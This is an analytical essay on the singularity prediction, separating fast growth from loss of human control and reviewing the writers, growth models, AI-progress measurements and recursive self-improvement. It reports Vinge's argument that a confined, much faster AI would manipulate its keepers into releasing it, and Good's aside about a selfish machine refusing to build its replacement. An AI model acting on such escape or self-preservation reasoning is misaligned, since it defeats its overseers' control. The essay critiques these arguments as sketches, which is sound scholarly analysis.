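# Uncontrollable technological acceleration: whether the prediction is coherent and how it differs from rapid progress

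## The prediction and where it came from

The prediction is that technology will advance faster and faster until people can no longer steer or stop it. Its best-known form is the technological singularity, now commonly defined as a hypothetical event in which technological growth accelerates beyond human control, with unforeseeable consequences for civilization. Mathematicians proposed versions of the idea from the 1950s on, science-fiction writers took it up, and in 2026 several technology executives declared that the event had begun.

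The phrase "accelerates beyond human control" contains two claims. The first is that some quantity that measures technology will grow at an increasing rate. The second is that at some point people will have no way to keep the results within bounds they have chosen. The word "beyond" implies that control is lost at a certain speed, which needs a separate argument. An invasive plant can take a century to spread across a country and still be impossible to remove, and fast growth often happens while somebody remains firmly in charge.

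### Claims about speed alone

Moore's law is the standard example of a claim about speed that implies nothing about control. Fortune describes it as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. It doesn't cover who decides what the chips are for, or whether anyone could halt production. The same is true of an economic forecast. If a finance ministry correctly predicted that output would grow by 7 percent a year for ten years, the economy would nearly double, which is very fast for a rich country, and the ministry would still set taxes throughout.

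Four terms from these examples recur in every version of the prediction. The *growth rate* of a quantity is its change per unit of time, divided by the quantity itself. If a factory owns 200 machines in January and 210 a year later, the growth rate is 10/200, or 5 percent a year. The *doubling time* is how long the quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. At 5 percent a year, that is ln 2 ÷ ln 1.05, or about 14 years. Moore's law gives a doubling time of two years, which corresponds to a growth rate of about 41 percent a year.

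Growth is *exponential* when the growth rate, and therefore the doubling time, stays constant. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. It grows by 1 in the first year and by 512 in the tenth, but the growth rate is 100 percent every year. People who call exponential growth "accelerating" usually mean that the yearly increases get larger, and this usage causes a good deal of confusion about the singularity.

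*Positive feedback* is a process in which growth produces the means of further growth. A savings account of 100 dollars at 10 percent interest gains 10 dollars in the first year, 11 in the second and 12.10 in the third, because the interest earns interest. If the owner withdraws the interest every year, the account earns only 10 dollars each year, without feedback. Growth is exponential when the strength of the feedback stays constant, as it does at a fixed interest rate, and follows other curves when the feedback strengthens or weakens.

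### The founding texts

The word "singularity" came into the discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's memorial article *John von Neumann* (1958), published the year after the mathematician's death. Ulam, his friend for twenty-five years, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam gave the conversation a single sentence in a long memoir and did not date it. He described it in his own words, so it is unclear how much of the phrasing was von Neumann's.

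In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function of a complex variable comes arbitrarily close to every value, so the function approaches no single value there. To two mathematicians, the term would have suggested that extrapolation breaks down, not that people lose control. The sentence contains nothing about control, and people could choose and direct a change that ended human affairs as they knew them. Von Neumann's reputation is also not much of a guarantee that the prediction is right. By Ulam's account, most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were correct, but after the war he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once.

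The claim about control is older than Ulam's article. In 1951, Alan Turing said that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early ideas). Turing also predicted rapid change, but in the ability of machines relative to people, while Ulam wrote about technology as a whole.

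Ulam's sentence also gives no cause for the acceleration. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) supplied one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. This is positive feedback, and Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. However, the passage gives no growth rate and no reason why the next improvement should be as easy to find as the last.

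Good was more careful about control than many of the people who quote him. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to Gizmodo, writers on the singularity almost always leave out this condition, along with the paper's opening sentence, in which Good claimed that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good made the benefit depend on people having control of the machine, and did not predict that they would lose control.

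A few years earlier, Good (1962) had proposed that there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He had also noticed that the feedback could stall if a selfish machine was unwilling to design its own replacement. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, dropped the condition. A mathematician and science-fiction writer, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said that a date before 2005 or after 2030 would surprise him. Computers were one route to it; networks, human–computer interfaces and biology were others. (He quoted Good's own forecast, that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century, at a time when seven years of that century remained.)

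Vinge argued by analogy that the change would be fast. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans try out plans in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such trials at much higher speed would outpace humans in turn, and might create their own successors at ever shorter intervals. From the human point of view, Vinge wrote, the change would be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He used "exponential" loosely. If each generation brings the same proportional gain and the intervals keep shrinking, the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.

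He did argue for the loss of control, in three steps:

- Governments could not prevent the event. Every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first.
- Keepers could not confine the machine. Vinge asked his readers to imagine themselves under house arrest, with masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about 32 seconds of the masters' time, and after some years of thought the prisoner would surely find "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release.
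- Built-in rules would not survive competition. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and people would favour the rivals.

These arguments are sketches. The house-arrest case assumes that the prisoner wants to get out and that its masters act on its advice, and the competition argument assumes that no agreement could bind all the competitors at once. But Vinge wrote that people start the process and are free to choose its initial conditions, though they may not know which choice is right.

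Vinge also described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". This repeats Ulam's idea that extrapolation breaks down, which is different from a loss of control. Meteorologists can predict a hurricane's path days ahead but cannot change it, while a chess player who cannot predict a stronger opponent's moves can still stop playing. Vinge claimed that both prediction and control would fail, and later writers have tended to treat the two failures as one.

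Vinge was clearer than most about what would count against his prediction. If nobody could automate the design work behind better hardware, he expected performance curves to level off in the early 2000s, leaving some very powerful machines but no runaway acceleration. He did not think fast progress without superhuman minds would count as a singularity, since it would bring only "a glut of technical riches" that the world never properly absorbed. He thought von Neumann had this ordinary kind of progress in mind.

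In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil based the prediction on a smooth exponential curve and gave it a date. He estimated that the power of information technologies doubles about every year, which multiplies it by about a thousand in ten years and a billion in thirty. He considered Moore's law one instance of this trend. One of his favourite examples, according to Fortune, is the Human Genome Project. Critics called the project hopeless because it was only 1 percent complete after seven of its fifteen planned years, but at one doubling a year, it would pass 100 percent in seven more.

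Kurzweil also held that the overall pace of technical change doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. The figure follows if each decade is counted at the pace it ends with: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. He placed the singularity at 2045, a point on this curve rather than a jump in it, when the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

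The curve depends heavily on the doubling time. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had roughly eighteen years earlier, when the first book came out. That is a doubling about every 16 months, whereas a doubling every 12 months would have given a factor of about 262,000. Kurzweil attributed the growth he reported to positive feedback, in which each advance in computing makes the next one easier to design.

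Kurzweil's 2005 account predicted that in 2045 progress would become too fast for "unenhanced human intelligence" to follow. The word "unenhanced" matters because he expected people to merge with their machines. In the later book he kept the date, denied that rates of change would become infinite, and wrote that people would enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt. He had also urged a crash programme for rapid response to new engineered viruses, which makes sense only if people can still respond to them.

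So his books mostly predict rapid progress and a limit on what unaided people can understand. But in Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he later described 2045 as the point "where we no longer have control of AI". Perhaps "we" means people without enhancements, in which case enhanced people would still be in control. If it means everybody, he had moved to Vinge's position.

### What the prediction has to specify

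Of these writers, only Turing and Vinge plainly said that people would lose control. Ulam and, mostly, Kurzweil asserted rapid change, while Good treated control as a condition. The common definition combines these claims under one name, so anyone testing it has to ask what a given speaker means by each part.

1. What quantity is growing? Transistors per chip, computing power per dollar, the skill of machines at designing machines, and "technology" at large are different things, and one can race ahead while another stands still.
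2. What kind of acceleration is it? The yearly additions may be getting larger at a constant growth rate, as in Kurzweil's doublings, or the growth rate may itself be rising, as in Vinge's ever shorter intervals.
3. What causes it? Good needed machines that could outdo human designers. Kurzweil thought the feedback had been at work in computing since before the transistor.
4. Whose control is at stake? A laboratory, a government and the United Nations have different powers, and one of them may lose control while another keeps it.
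5. Control over what? It could be the behaviour of a single machine, the pace of research, or the effects on everyone else. Someone who can switch off the machine may have no hold on the research, and halting the research would not undo effects that have already spread.

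## What it means for technology to accelerate

People call technology "accelerating" in three situations: its yearly gains are getting larger, its growth rate is rising so that each doubling takes less time than the one before, or its growth rate is climbing so steeply that the formula describing the growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Almost anything that grows will show larger yearly gains for a while. A rising growth rate is less common and much harder to measure, and no physical quantity can reach infinity.

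### Larger gains, rising rates and infinity

Suppose the number of electric cars in a country grows from 1 million to 4, 9, 16 and then 25 million in successive years. The yearly gain rises from 3 million cars to 5, 7 and then 9 million. Most people would say that the number of cars is accelerating, even though its yearly growth rate falls from 300 percent to 125, 78 and then 56.

Exponential growth also produces larger gains every year. Its equation is

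dx/dt = rx, with the solution x(t) = x₀e^(rt),

where x is the quantity, x₀ its starting value, t the time and r the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ r, however large x has become.

Ordinary claims of rapid progress require only that gains get larger. For example, the remark that more has changed in the last five years than in the previous twenty is true of anything that doubles every five years, because the last doubling added half of the present total and the previous four added about 47 percent. Even Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years of progress in one century assumes a pace that doubles every decade, which is a constant growth rate of about 7 percent a year.

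The claim that a growth rate is rising is stronger than the claim that growth is exponential at a constant rate. Suppose a quantity starts out growing by 2 percent a year, and the rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point every year. After 50 years the rate is 7 percent and the quantity has multiplied by 9.5, compared with 2.7 at a steady 2 percent. The quantity is still finite at every future date. Kurzweil made a claim of this kind in a 2001 essay, where he wrote that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially.

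In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the quantity. The simplest equation is

dx/dt = ax², with the solution x(t) = x₀ ÷ (1 − ax₀t),

where a is a constant. The growth rate is ax, so it doubles whenever x doubles. The denominator shrinks to zero at t = 1 ÷ (ax₀), where the formula gives infinity. With a = 0.02 and a starting value of 1, growth begins at 2 percent a year. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. Each takes half as long as the one before, and the whole endless series of doublings fits into 50 years.

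| Year | Steady 2% | Rate rising by 0.1 point a year | Hyperbolic, dx/dt = 0.02x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 4.95 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 8.85 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.72 | 9.49 | no finite value |

The two faster curves are nearly equal at year 40, but at year 50 one of them has no finite value. An observer who measured only the size of the quantity in year 40 could not tell which process was producing it.

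Growth reaches infinity in a finite time only if the intervals between doublings shrink quickly enough. This matters for Vinge's picture of machines that create their successors faster and faster. If successive doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, all of them finish within two years. If they take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months (12 months divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), the intervals also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so growth never reaches infinity. The date also depends heavily on how strongly the growth rate responds to size. If x in the example is raised to the power 1.1 instead of 2, growth still starts at 2 percent, but the formula reaches infinity after 500 years.

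When a hyperbola fits real data, its rise to infinity at a finite date is best read as a sign that the formula will stop holding. Something the equation doesn't describe has to change before then.

### How the choice of scale changes the picture

An exponential curve plotted on linear axes looks flat for a long time and then shoots up. The apparent "knee" is a product of the axes. If the graph is redrawn to end earlier, with the vertical axis rescaled to match, the same bend appears at an earlier date. The physicist Theodore Modis criticised Kurzweil for treating the knee as a real feature of the curve.

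On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a rising growth rate bends the line upward. For a hyperbola of the kind above, it is useful to plot 1 ÷ x against time, which gives a straight line that falls to zero on the date when x supposedly becomes infinite.

Percentages also make acceleration hard to measure, because they can't exceed 100. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an account of how the company uses coding agents, reports that the agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The two gains are nearly the same in percentage points. But the success rate grew by a larger factor on the longer tasks (2.7 against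 2), while failures fell by a larger share on the shorter ones (30 percent against 25). And a success rate of 46 percent can double at most once more, however good the agents become.

A claim that progress has sped up is incomplete without the scale used to measure progress. Growth rates have no meaning on scales that lack a true zero.

### Two measures of AI progress

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2024 the best score has risen in a nearly straight line. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch put the slope at 14 points a year; the step from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later works out at about 16.

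This index has an arbitrary zero, like the Celsius scale, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. A rise from 150 to 165 looks like 10 percent, but if Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the same rise would look like 30 percent. The index can therefore show a change of pace but not a growth rate, and a straight line on it does not mean that progress is merely linear.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their ability in minutes of human work, a unit with a true zero. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, called its 50 percent *time horizon*. The time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long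 the model can work alone.

Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of tasks, 228 instead of 170:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the new figure |
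|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The growth rate appears to rise from the top of the table to the bottom, but the table would look much the same whether the rate had been climbing all along or had changed once. This is because the three periods overlap and all include the same recent models. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, reads the data as two trends with a break during 2024, around when "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 arrived. On that reading, growth accelerated once and then continued exponentially at the faster rate.

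The new tasks account for some of the speed. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 57 and 35 percent, and raised those for GPT-5 by 55 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11 percent. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the trend line steeper, even though the models haven't changed. METR considered the new set an improvement but said the trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

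METR later fixed a mistake in its statistical model and explained the correction in a March post (METR, 2026). The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of older models by less. This changes the estimated horizons more than their growth rate. In a series that has doubled nearly eight times, lowering the final horizon by 20 percent would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to roughly 93 days.

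The amateur reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports the same conclusion. It accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, which METR had treated as exactly known. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, although a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the whole line on a logarithmic chart moves up or down, but its slope, and therefore the doubling time, stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler noted that METR may have introduced such an error by hiring stronger people for the harder tasks, which the public data could not rule out.

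A more basic problem is that equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that they are. He found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but get steadily more difficult beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading models crossed most of the easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 was at about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 was at about 40. So part of the apparent break in the trend in 2024 may come from measuring progress in human time. By the same argument, the doublings since then represent more progress than the earlier ones.

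METR ran out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models reliably. In February 2026 it estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice that of the best model two months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and the journalist Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the Mythos result, Marcus pointed out that the model was not far off the trend on Epoch's broader index. He also objected that success half the time is a low bar for reliable work.

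*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's November update, which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. When asked to design new tests for AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. A doubling time measured on automatically scored programming tasks may therefore not apply to research.

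The best evidence that the growth rate is still rising comes from one company's internal data. After eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's data, METR reported in November 2026 that the company's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8; The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR's overall estimate was about 2, and it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reasons for caution: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

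The evidence for acceleration depends partly on which models are included in the series. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models only, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump, after which progress continued at the old pace, with the same doubling time as before. Anthropic's unreleased models make this reading hard to sustain because they lie along a steeper line, which means a shorter doubling time.

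Naam, by contrast, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are much shorter on real work inside OpenAI and Google than on the tests. For tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. This is a serious objection to using the chart to forecast useful work, though five months of data from one company is also a short series.

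Overall, a faster pace since 2024 is well supported for tasks that a computer can score, and a further increase at Anthropic is likely. Nothing in these series points to a hyperbola. When METR compared fits for models released between 2019 and March 2025, the exponential did much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola. (Most of the faster period came later, so the comparison deserves repeating.)

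### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Logistic growth starts like an exponential and levels off. Its equation is

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), with the solution x(t) = K ÷ (1 + (K/x₀ − 1)e^(−rt)),

where K is the ceiling. While x is tiny compared with K, the bracket in the first equation is almost 1 and what remains is the equation for exponential growth. As x approaches K, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops. The yearly gains get larger until x reaches half the ceiling, although the growth rate falls from the very beginning. Someone who watches only the gains will therefore see acceleration for the whole first half of a process that is on its way to a halt.

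Here are three quantities that start at 1 and at first double about once a year:

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 24,681 | 970 |

After five years the curves differ by only about 3 percent, although their ceilings differ by a factor of a hundred. Any real measurement error would hide a gap that small, so data from the early years can't give a reliable estimate of the ceiling. METR gives this as its reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons. It had seen no slowdown, so it had data for only the left-hand side of the curve, and small changes in that data would produce very different ceilings.

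Even at half its ceiling, a logistic curve is only a factor of 2 below the exponential it first followed. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, so a single measurement that imprecise could miss the gap. Several models in a row below the old trend would be much more convincing evidence of a slowdown.

Modis has argued that natural growth always follows S-curves, including in technology. Physical limits make this plausible for any one quantity. But the argument doesn't establish whether the ceiling is 2 times or 2 million times the present level, and growth along an S-curve with a high ceiling could transform the world before it slowed. The chip industry also started new curves when old ones flattened, moving from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. Early data are not enough to determine how high the present curve will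 go, so people on both sides have turned to longer records.

### World output since 1500

The longest economic record shows a rising growth rate. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by about 0.3 percent a year between 1500 and 1820, 0.9 percent between 1820 and 1870, and 2.1 percent between 1870 and 1913. The doubling time fell from more than two centuries to 75 years and then to 33. Growth slowed somewhat through the two world wars and the Depression, then reached 4.9 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, a rate that doubles output in under 15 years.

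David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a hyperbolic type of model to estimates of world output reaching back to 10,000 BCE. He let random shocks push growth up or down, so that the model gave a range of futures. In the median one, output became infinite in 2047. Nobody, Roodman included, expects that to happen. His result shows that for most of recorded history, larger economies grew faster, and that continuing this pattern for a few more decades leads to an impossibility. (Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues had found a similar curve for world population in 1960.)

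World output has not followed the hyperbolic pattern since about 1970. It grew by around 3 percent a year in the last quarter of the twentieth century and has mostly stayed near that rate since, while hyperbolic growth would have required the rate to keep rising. The yearly gains are still larger than ever, because the economy is bigger. So world output is accelerating if the word means larger yearly gains, but not if it means a rising growth rate.

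The early figures are also somewhat doubtful. For most of the period before 1800 nobody recorded output, so historians largely estimate it by multiplying a guess at the population by a guess at the income of people living near subsistence. The hyperbolic growth in ancient output therefore largely reflects hyperbolic growth in estimated population. Population also complicates the recent slowdown, because its growth rate has fallen since the late 1960s, which lowers output growth even if technology improves as fast as before.

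Productivity is a closer measure of technology as a whole than computing power is. Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) examines total factor productivity, the part of output growth that remains after allowing for more workers, more schooling and more machines. In the United States it has grown since 1970 at only about a third of its pace between 1920 and 1970. Gordon's explanation is that electricity, the combustion engine, running water and modern medicine changed nearly everything people did, while computers changed mainly communication, entertainment and office work. His figures cover one country and don't rule out a later acceleration. But productivity growth slowed during forty years in which computing power doubled repeatedly, so the pace of chips can't simply be taken as the pace of technology.

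### Milestone charts

Kurzweil's longest record goes back to the origin of life. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he plotted major events in biological and human history, such as the first cells, the first mammals, writing and the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line that descends towards the present, and Kurzweil took this as evidence that evolution and technology form one accelerating process.

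However, a chart of this kind will produce such a line almost regardless of history. Suppose someone picks memorable events from about a million, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a perfect line on the chart. Someone who chose events the same way in 1500 would have drawn the same line, ending in 1500. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, made this objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), arguing that the chart always places the singularity at about the moment when someone draws it, because it measures time backwards from the present.

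The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that people pick events this way because they remember recent events in detail and compress distant ones, so the last century fills as much of a history book as the thousand years before it. If he is right, the apparent acceleration may come from how people remember history, and it would have looked just as real to earlier generations who thought history was nearing its climax.

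Kurzweil responded by using fifteen lists of milestones from different sources, including an encyclopaedia, a museum and several scientists, and showing that they all gave roughly the same line. This answers the charge that he picked the events to suit himself, but not Schmidhuber's objection, since fifteen authors who all remember the recent past better than the distant past will agree with one another. A better test would choose events by a rule that ignores how recent they are, or count something that leaves a physical trace.

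Modis had assembled many of these lists, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He found that a logistic curve fitted the milestones as well as an exponential did. The two curves give different forecasts because, on a logistic curve, the gaps between milestones shrink at first but eventually widen. The only way to check whether this happens is to agree beforehand on what will count as a milestone, and then wait.

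Kurzweil maintains that growth stays exponential and finite, but when Andrey Korotayev (2018) fitted an equation to the points on the milestone chart, the best fit was a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029. Korotayev took the date as a sign that the old pattern must break, and expected the pace of change to begin slowing around then. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil said that he never meant the "singularity" as a point of infinity. He compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which an outside observer can't see. That position is consistent, but it means the chart doesn't support his date of 2045, which rests entirely on his projections of computing power.

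## How progress could speed up further progress

A growth curve doesn't explain why growth should continue. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which better technology does more of the research that produces still better technology. In AI, this loop has four steps.

1. Researchers find a training method that needs half the computing power for the same result.
2. They spend the savings on training a more capable model.
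3. The model writes code, runs experiments and suggests further changes to the method.
4. With its help, the researchers find the next improvement sooner than they would have alone.

Writers on AI call this *recursive self-improvement*, often loosely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that some definitions cover any technology that contributes to its own improvement, such as computers, which engineers have used to design new computers for decades. They propose a stricter condition, *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress would keep speeding up even if people stopped adding researchers, chips and other outside inputs. A technology can contribute to its own improvement for a long time without meeting this condition, because each gain may lead to a smaller one.

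### Good's argument in premises

Good gave his argument for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned it into three premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

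1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++, but he qualified each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban. He allowed centuries for "before long" and decades for "soon after", so the argument does not depend on Vinge's or Kurzweil's dates.

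For the first premise, Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should eventually be able to produce it too. For the second, he argued that people can usually improve a method that works. If a learning algorithm produces a machine as intelligent as a human, a better algorithm should produce a more intelligent one. Copying a human brain into a computer would be an exception, because a more accurate copy would be no more intelligent than the original.

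The third premise contains Good's feedback. If people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, and each machine builds one that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the 49th machine will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people.

The argument works only if more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and considered it the argument's most crucial assumption. If a gain of 10 percent led to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, the machines would never get more than about 21 percent beyond the starting point. Chalmers thought the gains were more likely to grow, because a modest advantage in design ability seems to have let Turing design a computer when an average person could design nothing important. But one person's success in a new field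 is weak evidence of what would happen forty generations of designers later, when the field is mature.

Chalmers also saw that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured. If it works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restated the argument without referring to intelligence. This version requires one ability that, as it grows, makes a system better at creating systems with more of that ability, and other abilities that increase along with it. Programming is a plausible candidate for the first ability. But an explosion in programming skill would be much less interesting if skill at science or at making peace barely changed.

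### Intelligence explosions and speed explosions

In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a different loop, which Chalmers calls a speed explosion. Suppose that computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and that machines as capable as human engineers take over that work. Each doubling then halves the time needed for the next, so the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the whole series takes four years in total.

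An intelligence explosion and a speed explosion could each happen without the other. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last but always takes two years to build, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling about every 14.5 years. In a speed explosion alone, the machines think faster but are no more intelligent. If both happen together and speed doubles with each generation, the tenth generation arrives just before the end of the fourth year, 1,024 times as fast as the first designers and 2.6 times as intelligent.

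An intelligence explosion like the one Chalmers reconstructs doesn't have to accelerate, in the sense of a rising growth rate. The growth rate rises only if the gains get larger or the time between generations shrinks. Any step that takes a fixed amount of calendar time limits how far that time can shrink. If every generation of chips also needs six months in a factory, intervals of 24, 12, 6 and 3 months become 30, 18, 12 and 9 months, and later ones approach six months but never fall below it. Speed would end up doubling twice a year, which is extremely fast, but the doubling time would stop shrinking.

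### The research equation

Economists describe the loop with an equation based on a 1995 model by Charles Jones:

g = θ·S^λ·A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, g its growth rate, S the research effort and θ a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to effort. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort multiplies the growth rate by only 1.41, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29 percent if effort stays the same.

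With a team of fixed size and a positive β, progress slows as A rises. If the team instead grows by 3 percent a year, technology eventually grows at a steady 3 × λ ÷ β percent a year for as long as the team keeps growing at that rate, so the growth rate doesn't keep rising indefinitely in either case.

The result changes when technology supplies the research effort. If effort S doubles whenever technology A doubles, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises only if λ is greater than β. Each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before when λ − β is 0.2, and 1.15 times as long when it is −0.2. The table gives the years needed if the first doubling takes one year.

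| Doublings completed | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 10 | 20.2 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 20 | 100.9 |

In the first column, all further doublings would happen within the first 7.7 years. In the last column, the feedback loop is slowing down, but technology still grows by a factor of a million in about a century. A modest error in either exponent can move a forecast from one column to another.

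The threshold also depends on the assumption that research effort grows in proportion to technology. If a 1 percent improvement in technology raised effort by only half a percent, λ would have to be more than twice β.

### How quickly ideas become harder to find

The best-known estimates of β come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. They found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. With λ set to 1, they put β at about 0.2 for chip density and about 3 for the American economy as a whole. Each doubling of technology cuts the growth that a given research effort produces by 13 percent if β is 0.2 and by 87.5 percent if β is 3.

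For the economy as a whole, progress would slow down even if research effort kept pace with technology. The evidence from chips is more favourable to the feedback loop than the 18-fold increase in researchers suggests. Chip density rose about two-million-fold over the same period, so the difficulty of finding new ideas grew quite slowly relative to progress. If research effort had grown in step with density, the growth rate would have risen sharply. It stayed roughly constant because the number of researchers rose only 18-fold, about enough to offset the rising difficulty.

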